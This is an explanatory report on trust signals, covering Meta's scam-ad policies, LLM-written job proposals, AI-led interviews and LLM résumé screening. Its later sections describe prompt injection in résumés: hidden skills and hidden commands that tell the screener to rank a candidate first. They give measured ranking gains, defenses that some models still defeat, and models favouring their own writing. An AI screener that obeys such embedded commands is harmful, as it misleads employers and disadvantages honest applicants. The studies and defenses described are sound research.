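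To avoid wrongful removals, Meta left up ads from top Chinese agencies that its software had flagged until a person reviewed them, which could take days. This gave scammers an opening, because agencies rented out accounts with this protection. Horwitz used rented accounts to run ads suggesting a 10% weekly return, which reached more than 20,000 users. Meta's AI tool offered ten alternative versions, including one that promised steady weekly income from a "proven system".

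### Cleaning up what regulators searched

Meta runs a public Ad Library that lets anyone search the ads on its platforms. In 2024 Japanese regulators used it to judge how well Meta was dealing with scams. Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scam ads they found. Eventually they went four days without finding any. Staff wrote that the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not introduce the advertiser verification that Meta had feared, and Meta adopted the tactic in other countries.

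Stone said it was disingenuous to call this misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He is right that deleting the ads reduces the number on the platforms, but it can reduce a regulator's count by a much larger proportion. If a platform has 10,000 scam ads and a regulator's usual searches would find 500 of them, deleting those 500 reduces the regulator's count to zero and the actual number by only 5%. The searches had given the regulator a rough sample of all scam ads, and Meta's deletions made that sample unrepresentative. A regulator could protect its sample by changing its search terms often and keeping them private.

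### Verifying who pays for ads

An advertiser who can open a new account under an invented name loses little when a platform bans the old one. *Advertiser verification* requires advertisers to prove their identity first. Like email sender authentication, it makes a bad record harder to escape but doesn't show that the advertiser is honest.

Meta staff estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. They planned to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation and said verification was "not a silver bullet".

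Taiwan did require advertiser verification. Its Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act took effect in July 2024 and covers large platforms including Google, Facebook, LINE and TikTok, according to TVBS, a Taiwanese broadcaster. Regulators told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta staff calculated that the fines for ignoring the rule would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. The fines that followed were much smaller. In August 2025, Taipei Times (2025) reported a penalty of NT$2.5 million, about $82,000, after Meta failed to remove false ads within 24 hours of notice.

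The results look very different depending on who measured them:

| Source | What it measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's internal tests | scam ads in places that required verification, immediately afterward | down by as much as 29% |
| Taiwan's digital ministry | high-risk financial and investment ads found per week, 2024 peak to June 2026 | from 77,484 to about 388 |
| Taiwan's digital ministry | impersonation scam ads found per week, 2024 peak to June 2026 | from 38,139 to about 670 |
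| Taiwan's police | reported telecom and online fraud, August 2024 to July 2026 | cases down 43%, losses down 71% |

Meta's figure comes closest to measuring the effect of verification alone. The figures in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026) also reflect takedown deadlines, government scanning and public reports. They compare the worst week with an average one, and could be too optimistic if scammers have learned to avoid the patterns the ministry scans for. The police figures, reported by Kocpc (2026), a regional technology site, are more useful for judging harm because they count victims' losses, although many of the frauds they cover didn't begin with an ad. Together, these sets of figures make a real improvement likely, but not one as large as 99%.

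Data from Taiwan's public reporting site also show why platforms shouldn't remove ads based on a complaint alone. Authorities confirmed fraud in 542,082 (49%) of the roughly 1.1 million reports made by July 2026. Some of the rest may have been scams that couldn't be confirmed, but automatically removing every reported ad would have taken down many legitimate ones.

Some of the scam advertising blocked in Taiwan moved to other countries. Many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same ads more often elsewhere. Meta staff wrote in March 2025 that revenue had been "rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move too. Meta therefore recovered much of the lost revenue, and the worldwide reduction in scams must have been smaller than Taiwan's. In the Reuters test, Meta's system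 blocked Horwitz's unverified ads in Taiwan and Singapore but accepted them in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

Other countries have narrower requirements. In India, Meta asks advertisers of securities and investments for registration with the financial regulator, with alternatives for exempt advertisers (*Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India*, 2025). In Thailand, the requirement applies only to advertisers who meet Meta's risk criteria (Hyde-Carter, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*, 2025). Google also checks financial advertisers' authorization with national regulators, and credits this system with blocking or removing 327.8 million unauthorized financial ads worldwide (*Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe*). A license is harder to fake or borrow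 than a name, and is better evidence of whether an investment offer is legitimate.

In March 2026, Meta said it wanted verified advertisers to provide 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, according to PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams* (2026). The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as small family firms (EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns*). A revenue target leaves room for scam ads, because scams and banned goods made up only about 10% of revenue even in Meta's own high estimate. The policy's effect therefore depends largely on how well Meta identifies the low-risk businesses it exempts.

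On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, by failing to protect users from scam ads. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests advertiser verification, better tools for reporting scams and more training for reviewers. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said that in the past year it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of annual worldwide revenue, or over $12 billion based on 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion. In internal documents, Meta had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, far less than the $7 billion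 a year that staff thought the riskiest scam ads brought in.

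## Job applications after tailoring became free

An employer reading job applications also has to judge strangers by what they choose to show. Anyone can claim to be keen and well suited to a job. But writing a letter tailored to a particular advertisement used to take effort, and capable applicants needed less of it, so the letter could work as a signal in Spence's sense. LLMs can now write such a letter for anyone in seconds.

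The best evidence on what happened next comes from Freelancer.com, a site where employers post short jobs and workers around the world apply with a price and a written proposal. The company records the text of each proposal and the time of each click. In April 2023 it gave some workers a tool that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who used it.

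### What tailoring was worth

Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had an LLM score proposals 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine criteria. Five concern the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four cover relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The job-specific scores count double, but they drop to zero if the proposal is almost a copy of another one by the same worker. The final score runs from 0 to 18.

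The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on a job and the application, which they could do for about 70% of applications. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this time averaged under a minute and a half, but when the same worker spent longer on a proposal, it tended to score higher. Among workers who got the job, those whose proposals scored one standard deviation higher were about five percentage points more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Accounting for effort reduced that difference by about 40%.

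Before LLMs, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149. This effect came from the job-specific part of the score, and the four general criteria had no detectable value to employers.

| Freelancer.com coding jobs | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Share of applications from workers never yet hired on the site | 12.5% | 20.7% |
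| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that matches a one-standard-deviation higher tailoring score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut that matches a one-standard-deviation better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The last three "after" figures cover only jobs posted from late March 2024, when employers and workers had had about a year to adjust to the writing tool. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, a level that few people had reached by hand. Tailoring scores no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job successfully. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer to write scored lower. Time spent on a proposal still predicted good work, but employers can't observe that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal.

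Employers lost interest because they could now learn much less about a worker from whether a proposal was tailored. They could still tell tailored proposals from generic ones, and the scores were more spread out than before.

### A simulated market without signals

A before-and-after comparison can't show how the loss of this signal changed who got hired, because LLMs also affected what work employers outsource and how fast workers can do it. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the market as it was before LLMs, estimating each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from their asking price and the effort they put into applying. They then simulated the market without written proposals, so that employers saw only prices and characteristics such as reputation and country.

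In the simulated market, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are not counts of real hires after 2022.

The shift is large partly because visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers have little else to judge it by. Able workers also tend to have higher costs, so when proposals stop mattering and employers choose more by price, they hire less able workers on average. Able workers with high costs lose the most, as employers hire them 24% less often. Average pay falls by 5%. Employers as a group end up about as well off as before, because they get weaker workers but pay less for them.

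The simulation probably overstates what had happened by 2024, since it treats proposals as completely uninformative, while real employers still gave tailoring some weight. The model also estimates ability partly from effort on applications, so a skilled programmer who never bothered with proposals would count as less able than one who did. The 19% figure therefore applies to people who used to show their ability through their proposals, and may not hold for skill in general.

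### More weight on reputation

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied the launch of the writing tool itself in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, using 5.8 million bids on web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many words a proposal shared with the job description, giving rarer words more weight. This measure is cruder than an LLM's scores, but before the launch it also predicted whom employers hired.

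Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers who had written generic proposals gained the most, which narrowed the gap between good and bad writers. GPT-4, a much better general-purpose model, came out a month before the tool, which complicates the comparison. The researchers assume that GPT-4's effect had stabilized by the time the tool arrived.

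After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private chats that employers start with applicants) fell by 52%. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The drop began in the first month, and employers who had recently hired on the site reacted more strongly (51%) than those who hadn't (29%).

Callbacks became 70% less sensitive to tailoring in proposals written with the tool and 36% less sensitive in those written without it. Some applicants in the second group may have used ChatGPT instead. But employers could not reliably tell which proposals people had written themselves, so those who still did so must have lost some of the credit for it.

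Employers relied more on work history. They gave a worker's reputation score 22% more weight in callbacks, although its weight in final offers did not clearly change. Galdin and Silbert's data suggest a similar shift in hiring itself over a longer period (last row of the table).

This should hurt newcomers, who have no reputation to show, and especially able newcomers, because a well-tailored proposal was one of their few ways to stand out. Neither study measures that harm directly. In the simulation, hiring rates changed much less for groups with different visible characteristics than for workers of different ability. That would be consistent with weaker newcomers gaining some of the jobs that stronger newcomers lose.

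### How both studies can be right

Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. Average bids and winning bids also held steady. The steady hiring rate is compatible with a simulation in which hiring becomes much less meritocratic, because an employer who picks a weaker worker has still made a hire. Even with no signals, the simulated share of jobs that employers fill falls by only 1.5%, which would be hard to spot in a chart of weekly totals. Cui and colleagues have no measure of ability, so they can't tell whether employers began choosing different people.

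The two studies are harder to reconcile on pay. The simulation predicts that winning bids will fall by 5%, and Cui and colleagues saw no such fall. But their data end five months after the launch, when tailoring had lost only about half its influence on callbacks. Galdin and Silbert's data cover a longer period, and the average winning bid did fall by nearly 5%. But so did the average of all bids, and the cause could be something other than the loss of signals.

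It is still unclear how much of the simulated damage has actually occurred. Employers on Freelancer.com do not seem much worse off, since the share of jobs completed was only 1% lower after ChatGPT than before. But completion is a coarse measure, and losing a signal does unusually little harm there because employers can check every experienced worker's ratings. Cui and colleagues warn that first-time job seekers and college applicants may have nothing comparable to offer.

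### When writing help does no harm

Better writing doesn't always mislead employers. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment with 480,948 people who joined an online labor market in June and July 2021. A random half got software that underlined errors in their profiles and suggested corrections. Employers hired members of this group 8% more often in their first month and paid those they hired 10% more per hour.

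Employers rated workers who had the software no lower than other workers and were just as likely to rehire them. If employers had been using good writing as a sign of ability, the software should have led them to hire worse workers and give lower ratings. Wiles and colleagues conclude that clear writing mainly helps employers see what an applicant can do. Two of the three researchers consult for the marketplace, but the experiment was randomized and the employers' ratings were private.

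The result is weak evidence about proposals written by an LLM. The 2021 software could only correct what a person had already written, and it worked on a general profile that the worker wrote once and used for every application. Because the profile had never shown interest in a particular job, correcting it didn't affect that signal. A tool that writes a new letter for each job removes the signal of interest that a tailored letter used to give. The experiment also could not measure how many of the extra hires came at the expense of other workers.

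*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 343 people wrote job applications or startup pitches, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't. They wrote each text without ChatGPT and then revised it with its help. People with experience of hiring or investing in those fields, 801 in all, read the texts and estimated how likely each writer was to have real experience.

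ChatGPT made these estimates 4% to 9% less accurate and made the evaluators 6% to 9% more interested in paying for other evidence, such as a background check. The evaluators knew which texts ChatGPT had helped with, but real employers seldom know this.

As in Spence's model, a tool that helps novices more than experts makes the two groups harder to tell apart. But a tool that helps experts more has the opposite effect. Suppose an expert's letter is worth 6 points and a novice's 4. If ChatGPT adds 3 points to the expert's letter and 1 to the novice's, the gap doubles from 2 points to 4.

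Overall, novices gained slightly more than experts from using ChatGPT. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, experts gained more, and evaluators judged them more accurately than without ChatGPT. Their unaided letters had partly measured their English. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people who have worked in an industry know enough of its English vocabulary to guide ChatGPT, even if their general English is weak.

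### More applications to read

The number of applications per job on Freelancer.com more than doubled after ChatGPT's release. Most of the increase came from more people applying, since the average number of applications per worker rose only from 10.4 to 12.8. Each application became 55% less likely to succeed. Judging by their clicks, employers considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12, so a growing share went unread.

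Galdin and Silbert's figures are the most reliable available because they come from the site's own records, but they don't show how much of the growth LLMs caused. Cui and colleagues saw no large jump after the writing tool's launch. They point out that Freelancer.com limits workers' monthly bids. The effect could be much greater where there is no such limit. They cite a *New York Times* report that applications on LinkedIn rose 45% in a year, an increase many people attribute partly to AI.

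*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes an opening for a junior web engineer that received 34,493 applications. A recruiter who spent one minute on each would need about 14 weeks of full-time work to read them all.

### Interviews run by AI

Supervised work samples and in-person interviews make it harder for applicants to use hidden help. But both take staff time, so employers have usually saved them for a few finalists. An AI interviewer can question everyone who applies, and several recent experiments have tested how well this works.

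For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test.

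Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants interviewed by the AI and 8.70% of those interviewed by a person. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to work for the company for at least a month. The AI covered slightly more of the required topics and drew out more of the kinds of answers that had predicted offers in human interviews.

The recruiters scored AI-led interviews more generously than the ones they had conducted themselves, so some of the extra offers may reflect leniency. Any leniency did no obvious harm, as people who accepted an offer were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month if they came from the AI group. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the workers hired were no less productive. After the experiment ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans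 at Recruiting?*, he cautions that such interviews probably suit high-volume, structured jobs best.

Aka and colleagues tested what an AI interview adds to a résumé, using a system made by micro1, a company where two of the researchers work. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. Some recruiters then chose finalists from résumés and an automated résumé score, while others also saw a report on the interview. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen the reports passed 46% of the finalists chosen with the reports and 29% of those chosen without them.

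A second experiment, with the 34,493 applicants for the junior web job, found a similar gap of 20 percentage points. Both estimates are imprecise. The first is consistent with a true gain of anywhere from about 1 to 34 points, and the second could be due to chance.

The interviews also exposed false claims. In the second experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed an interview had listed a required skill but showed no command of it. A human expert who checked 60 recordings agreed with the AI on 96% of such judgments.

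This kind of evidence may offset some of the harm to newcomers from the greater weight on reputation. Aka and colleagues used past data from micro1 to test how well a statistical model could predict which candidates would pass the final interview. In pairs of junior candidates where one had passed and one had failed, the model ranked the one who had passed higher 62% of the time using conventional information. Adding the AI interview raised this to 79%. For more senior candidates, whose résumés contain more information, it raised the figure only from 78% to 86%.

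### Who drops out, and who might cheat

The AI interview saves the employer time but takes up the applicant's, and about 75% of the people Aka and colleagues invited never completed it. Completing it could itself be a signal, much as writing a letter was, if people who want the job are more willing to spend that time. Some evidence supports this, as applicants who completed the interview seem to have been looking for work more seriously. Five months later, 21% of those who had completed it and failed reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who hadn't completed it.

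But willingness to sit through an interview may also be a sign of having few other options. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned over 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States to different interview procedures. Compared with having no interview, having to record answers to set questions without an interviewer cut the share who continued with their application by 53%, while a live online interview with a person cut it by 20%. The recorded format put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and it put off women more than men.

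Spence's condition fails if the strongest applicants find the procedure most burdensome, for example because they have better offers elsewhere. An employer could then choose accurately among those who remain and still hire worse people. In this experiment the choosing went well, since an AI's scores of the recordings predicted applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well as recruiters' scores did. A conversation with an AI may deter fewer people than a recording does. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of applicants who had a choice picked the AI over a human, and only 5% of those interviewed by the AI ended the interview early because they didn't want to talk to one.

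Applicants who chose an AI interviewer scored lower on the language and reasoning tests than those who chose a person. They may have wanted convenience or expected the AI interview to be easier to do well in. Recruiters gave less weight to interview scores and more to the language test when an AI conducted the interview.

An applicant at home can also have a chatbot suggest answers during the interview. Micro1's reports include an automated proctoring score, so the company evidently expects some cheating. The experiments give much better evidence on what AI interviews add than on how well they resist such help. Most applicants also probably had little practice with AI interviewers at the time, and the gains may shrink as people learn which answers score well.

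## Résumé screening by language models

Employers increasingly use LLMs to read résumés and narrow the applicants to a manageable number before interviews. Castleman, Shen and colleagues note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many organizations use general-purpose models without adapting them to the task.

### From file to ranking

Applicants usually upload a PDF. Software extracts the text and often sorts it into fields such as skills, education and past jobs. It may also compare these fields with keywords from the job advertisement. An LLM then reads the text or the fields together with the employer's instructions and returns a verdict, a score or a ranking. A recruiter may open only the résumés near the top.

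The applicant controls everything in the résumé file. Better wording may raise the résumé's score even if the qualifications stay the same. The file can also contain text that the software extracts but a person looking at the page can't see. Some hidden text lists extra qualifications, and some gives the LLM commands. These commands can work because the employer's instructions and the applicant's words may reach the LLM as one stream of text.

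LLM screeners make many mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open models on 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted the résumé every time. When asked to check qualifications one by one, the models detected missing ones at rates from 26% to 87%. All four also picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, two of the models picked the weaker résumé more often than the stronger one.

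An employer can correct for the effect of résumé order by running each comparison both ways, and applicants can't exploit it because they don't control the order. But applicants can change how their résumés read, and *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) lists AI-polished prose and layout among the changes that made LLM screening least stable.

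### Models that prefer their own writing

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether LLMs favor résumés they wrote themselves. The study started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were common. Each LLM used the rest of the résumé to write a new executive summary, the short paragraph at the top. It then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person, its own and the human-written one.

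The five largest models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This is the gap between a model's chance of choosing its own summary and its chance of choosing the human one, after statistical adjustment for length, tone and other measurable features of the writing. GPT-4o's gap of 82% means it picks its own summary 91% of the time, while a gap of 67% corresponds to about 84%.

The adjustment can't capture everything that makes one summary better than another, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare samples. Three of the models consistently chose their own summary even where people had preferred the human-written one. The models favored their own summaries less consistently when the alternative came from another model. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own by 12% to 15.5%, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's. Much of the main figure may therefore reflect a preference for AI writing in general.

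To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers made a pool of ten résumés, two for each of five candidates, and had an LLM shortlist four. Across 24 occupations, the résumés with AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Each candidate's two résumés showed the same qualifications and differed only in the writing. In a real pool, differences in experience would often matter more than the writing.

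Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they took a majority vote among the large model and two small ones that showed little self-preference.

| Self-preference against human writing | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61% | 30% | 60% |
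| Majority vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The instruction adds almost no expense but worked well on only one model. The vote worked on all three, though it would reduce bias somewhat even if the small models chose at random. Two random voters would both disagree with the large model, and so overrule it, a quarter of the time. That alone would cut a gap of 82% to 41%, and it would also halve the large model's advantage over chance in picking the better summary. The small models reduced the bias more than random votes would. But the comparison of remedies covers only bias, so an employer can't tell from it how much the vote reduces accuracy.

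All the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, with and without the candidate's CV.

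When the evaluators saw only the letter, a candidate's score ranged on average from 0.53 points below the candidate's mean to 0.45 above it, depending on which model wrote the letter. When they also saw the CV, the best writing model's advantage shrank to 0.12 points. With both documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the largest self-preference, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none. On CVs alone, the evaluators scored well-matched candidates 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones, about ten times the largest self-preference.

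Pagan and colleagues also gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters from one model and the 25 weaker ones letters from another. When everyone used the same model, about two of the stronger candidates fell out of the top 25 because the scores are noisy. In the worst pairing, about 1.8 more did. The stronger candidates' letters in that pairing came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run on a laptop for free. The researchers see a disadvantage for applicants who can't pay for better tools, although free chatbots also offer much stronger models than this one.

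Measurable features of the writing explained most of the preferences, above all how closely a letter matched the job advertisement. So LLM screeners reward the kind of tailoring that stopped predicting good work on Freelancer.com. Pagan and colleagues included no human-written letters, so their results don't update the 67% to 82% figure, but they suggest that self-preference matters much less when every applicant uses a capable LLM and the screener sees a full CV.

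### Hidden text in real résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company. Its main detector looks for text that would be invisible on the page, such as text that matches the background. An LLM then judges whether someone hid it to influence screening. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

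The researchers estimated from samples they checked by hand that 86.1% of flags were correct. The wrong ones typically came from decorative text, watermarks and unusual page headers. Zhang and colleagues call the 1% figure a lower bound because the detector also misses some cases, but their own checks don't establish that it is one. They also ran 62,029 of the résumés through a second detector. The main detector flagged 793 of these, but the two detectors together found only an estimated 724 real cases. The researchers also checked 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found no hidden text, but a sample that small could easily miss a rate of 1%.

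More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid only qualifications, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from a job advertisement. The rest contained hidden commands, like the ones some researchers have put in papers to sway AI reviewers. Zhang and colleagues count both as prompt injection, but hidden skills are closer to the white-on-white keywords of early web pages. Applicants were using hidden skills by 2019, and these can improve a keyword match even if no LLM reads the résumé. A command works only if it is still in the text after extraction and an LLM then reads and follows it, which may explain why commands are rarer.

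This mix defeats detectors built to recognize commands. The researchers tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text. Two caught 5% and 7% of the résumés with hidden text. The third caught 87%, but more than 99% of the résumés it flagged had no hidden text.

Kingery (2026) writes in Duke University's press release, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, that "the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025", which suggests a rapid spread. The paper contains no sevenfold figure. In the collection that covers those months, the share of résumés with hidden text fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0%. In another collection, going back to 2019, the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% through 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

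The two accounts are compatible if the press release counts résumés. The paper estimates the monthly number of résumés with hidden text by multiplying their share by the total number of résumés, and this number rose because the total grew. If the share fell by a third while the number rose sevenfold, hireEZ must have handled about ten times as many résumés. Employers then faced far more hidden text, even though each résumé was less likely to contain any.

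Zhang and colleagues had no hiring decisions to compare and chose not to test live systems, so they don't know whether any of the hidden text worked. Kingery reports that hidden text can come with a template, so some applicants may not have known it was there.

### What an injected sentence can gain

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether injected text can change a ranking. They had an LLM rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. They added a sentence to one or more of the résumés that either praised the candidate or told the LLM to rank that candidate first. Neither sentence added a qualification, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of listing skills in hidden text, which is what most real cases involve.

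The table shows how many places a candidate gained on average when nobody else in the pool injected anything.

| Who injected the sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| A stronger candidate in a mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A weaker candidate in a mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

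A candidate among ten equals has an average rank of 5.5, so they can rise by at most 4.5 places on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the candidate almost to the top whether they injected praise or a command into their résumé. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored the praise but often followed the command.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain shrank steadily as more of the ten equal candidates used the sentence, and it was close to zero once about eight did. Much of this decline is arithmetic. If every candidate who uses the sentence moves above every candidate who doesn't, the *k* who use it share the top *k* places and gain an average of (10 − *k*)/2 places, which is 4.5 for one candidate, 1 for eight and 0 for ten.

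However, candidates would still benefit from injecting commands even if everyone else did. Under the same assumption, the only candidate to inject moves from an average rank of 5.5 to 1. If all nine others inject, a candidate who doesn't comes last, and one who does averages 5.5. Injecting improves a candidate's average rank by 4.5 places in both cases. Real hiring is far from saturation, since only about 1% of résumés contain hidden text and few of those contain commands.

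In the mixed pools, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years, the minimum for the job. Weaker candidates often gained more places than stronger ones, partly because they had more room to rise. Baxi and colleagues say that weaker candidates occasionally overtook stronger ones. This understates the effect when the injected sentence was a command and DeepSeek-V3.2 did the ranking. The weaker candidates' average rank before injection was 8 at worst, which would mean they always took the bottom five places. An average gain of 6.5 places therefore put the injecting candidate at about 1.5 or better, ahead of nearly all the stronger ones. Praise helped weaker candidates in only 41% of rounds, but when it did, they rose by at least seven places on average.

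When several candidates of the same quality injected commands, their gains again shrank. These effects could be much larger or smaller in a real system, because the experiment used one job, two models and a single measure of quality. The experiment also sent the text straight to the LLM without first sorting it into fields, a step that might have removed a command.

### Keeping applicants out of the instructions

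*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes an open-source defense that treats hidden text and commands separately. It first keeps only the text a person would see on the page, then removes invisible characters and phrases that look like commands. It puts what remains in a marked block, and the employer instructs the LLM to judge the contents of that block but never to follow orders in it.

Barach tested this on 72 synthetic résumés with injected commands. All 72 manipulated a system with no defense. With the filters but no marked block, 16.7% still worked, because the filters missed reworded commands. With the block alone, none worked. This last result follows from the design of the test, because the simulated screener obeys commands outside the block and never obeys those inside it. Barach acknowledges this and expects real LLMs to ignore commands inside the block less reliably.

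Roy and colleagues tried similar separation on their four real LLMs. Without protection, three of the four often followed commands in a résumé. In the best case, warning the model that the résumé was only material to judge and marking the résumé's text cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%. The warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the commands even with both measures. An employer therefore has to test the defense on the model it uses.

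Reading the LLM's explanation is a poor substitute for such a test. Roy and colleagues examined 93 cases in which a command from an applicant or an unauthorized employee reversed the verdict, and the stated reasons had new errors in all of them. In one case, the model marked a requirement as met that it had previously marked as unmet. A recruiter who read only the explanation could easily miss that something had gone wrong.

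Hiding a command also makes it easier to detect. ResumeShield's detector caught every command that Barach had hidden, however it was worded. It missed four commands, all of them reworded and placed where a recruiter could read them.

The marked block doesn't stop the LLM from counting hidden skills, because the LLM is supposed to judge skills. Reading only the visible text removes them and addresses most of what Zhang and colleagues found. ResumeShield's first version can't do this for PDFs. Zhang and colleagues' detector can find hidden text in PDFs for about $0.0001 per résumé, and hireEZ now uses it. An employer can then ignore the hidden text, as Google does with bad links, instead of rejecting an applicant who may not have known about it.

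### A second ticket for every résumé

Removing hidden text doesn't help an applicant whose visible writing is less polished than everyone else's. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the employer use an LLM to improve every résumé and consider both the improved version and the original, which gives each applicant two chances to pass.

The idea came from an experiment in which Cohen and colleagues had several LLMs improve résumés from the technology sector, then scored the results with an open-source program called Resume Matcher. For a product manager job, the strongest models raised the scores of résumés from people in other occupations to the level of product managers' unimproved résumés. Cheaper models helped much less. Improving a résumé a second time added little, so the employer's rewrite should mostly help people who haven't already used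 a good LLM.

Their mathematical model assumes that an LLM replaces a résumé's style with a new one, partly at random, but doesn't change the facts. It also assumes that better facts or style never lower the score, and that applicants with good AI tools are on average as qualified as those with bad ones. The employer wants to pass as many qualified people as possible without passing anyone unqualified.

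Suppose a résumé's score is the sum of its points for facts and style, with at most 25 for style. If unqualified applicants get at most 50 points for facts, a cutoff of 76 rejects them all, however often anyone rewrites their résumés. A second version of a résumé can then help only qualified applicants.

Now suppose that a qualified applicant's own résumé never reaches the cutoff, but an LLM's version reaches it 60% of the time. Without the scheme, qualified people who use the LLM pass 60% of the time and the others never do. With a second ticket, the others get one rewrite and pass 60% of the time, while LLM users get two and pass 84% of the time. The gap falls from 60 percentage points to 24, and a third ticket would reduce it to 9.6. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in their model, a second ticket improves both accuracy and fairness, and the gap shrinks exponentially toward zero as the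 employer adds tickets. They also report that the scheme improved accuracy and fairness when they tested it on real résumés with Resume Matcher.

The guarantee fails if an LLM can change the facts in a résumé. If the applicant's or employer's LLM invents a skill while rewriting, an unqualified person may pass, and each extra ticket adds another chance of this. Keeping out every unqualified person may also require a very high cutoff. In the product manager test, a cutoff above the scores of all the improved résumés from other occupations would probably have rejected many suitable people too.

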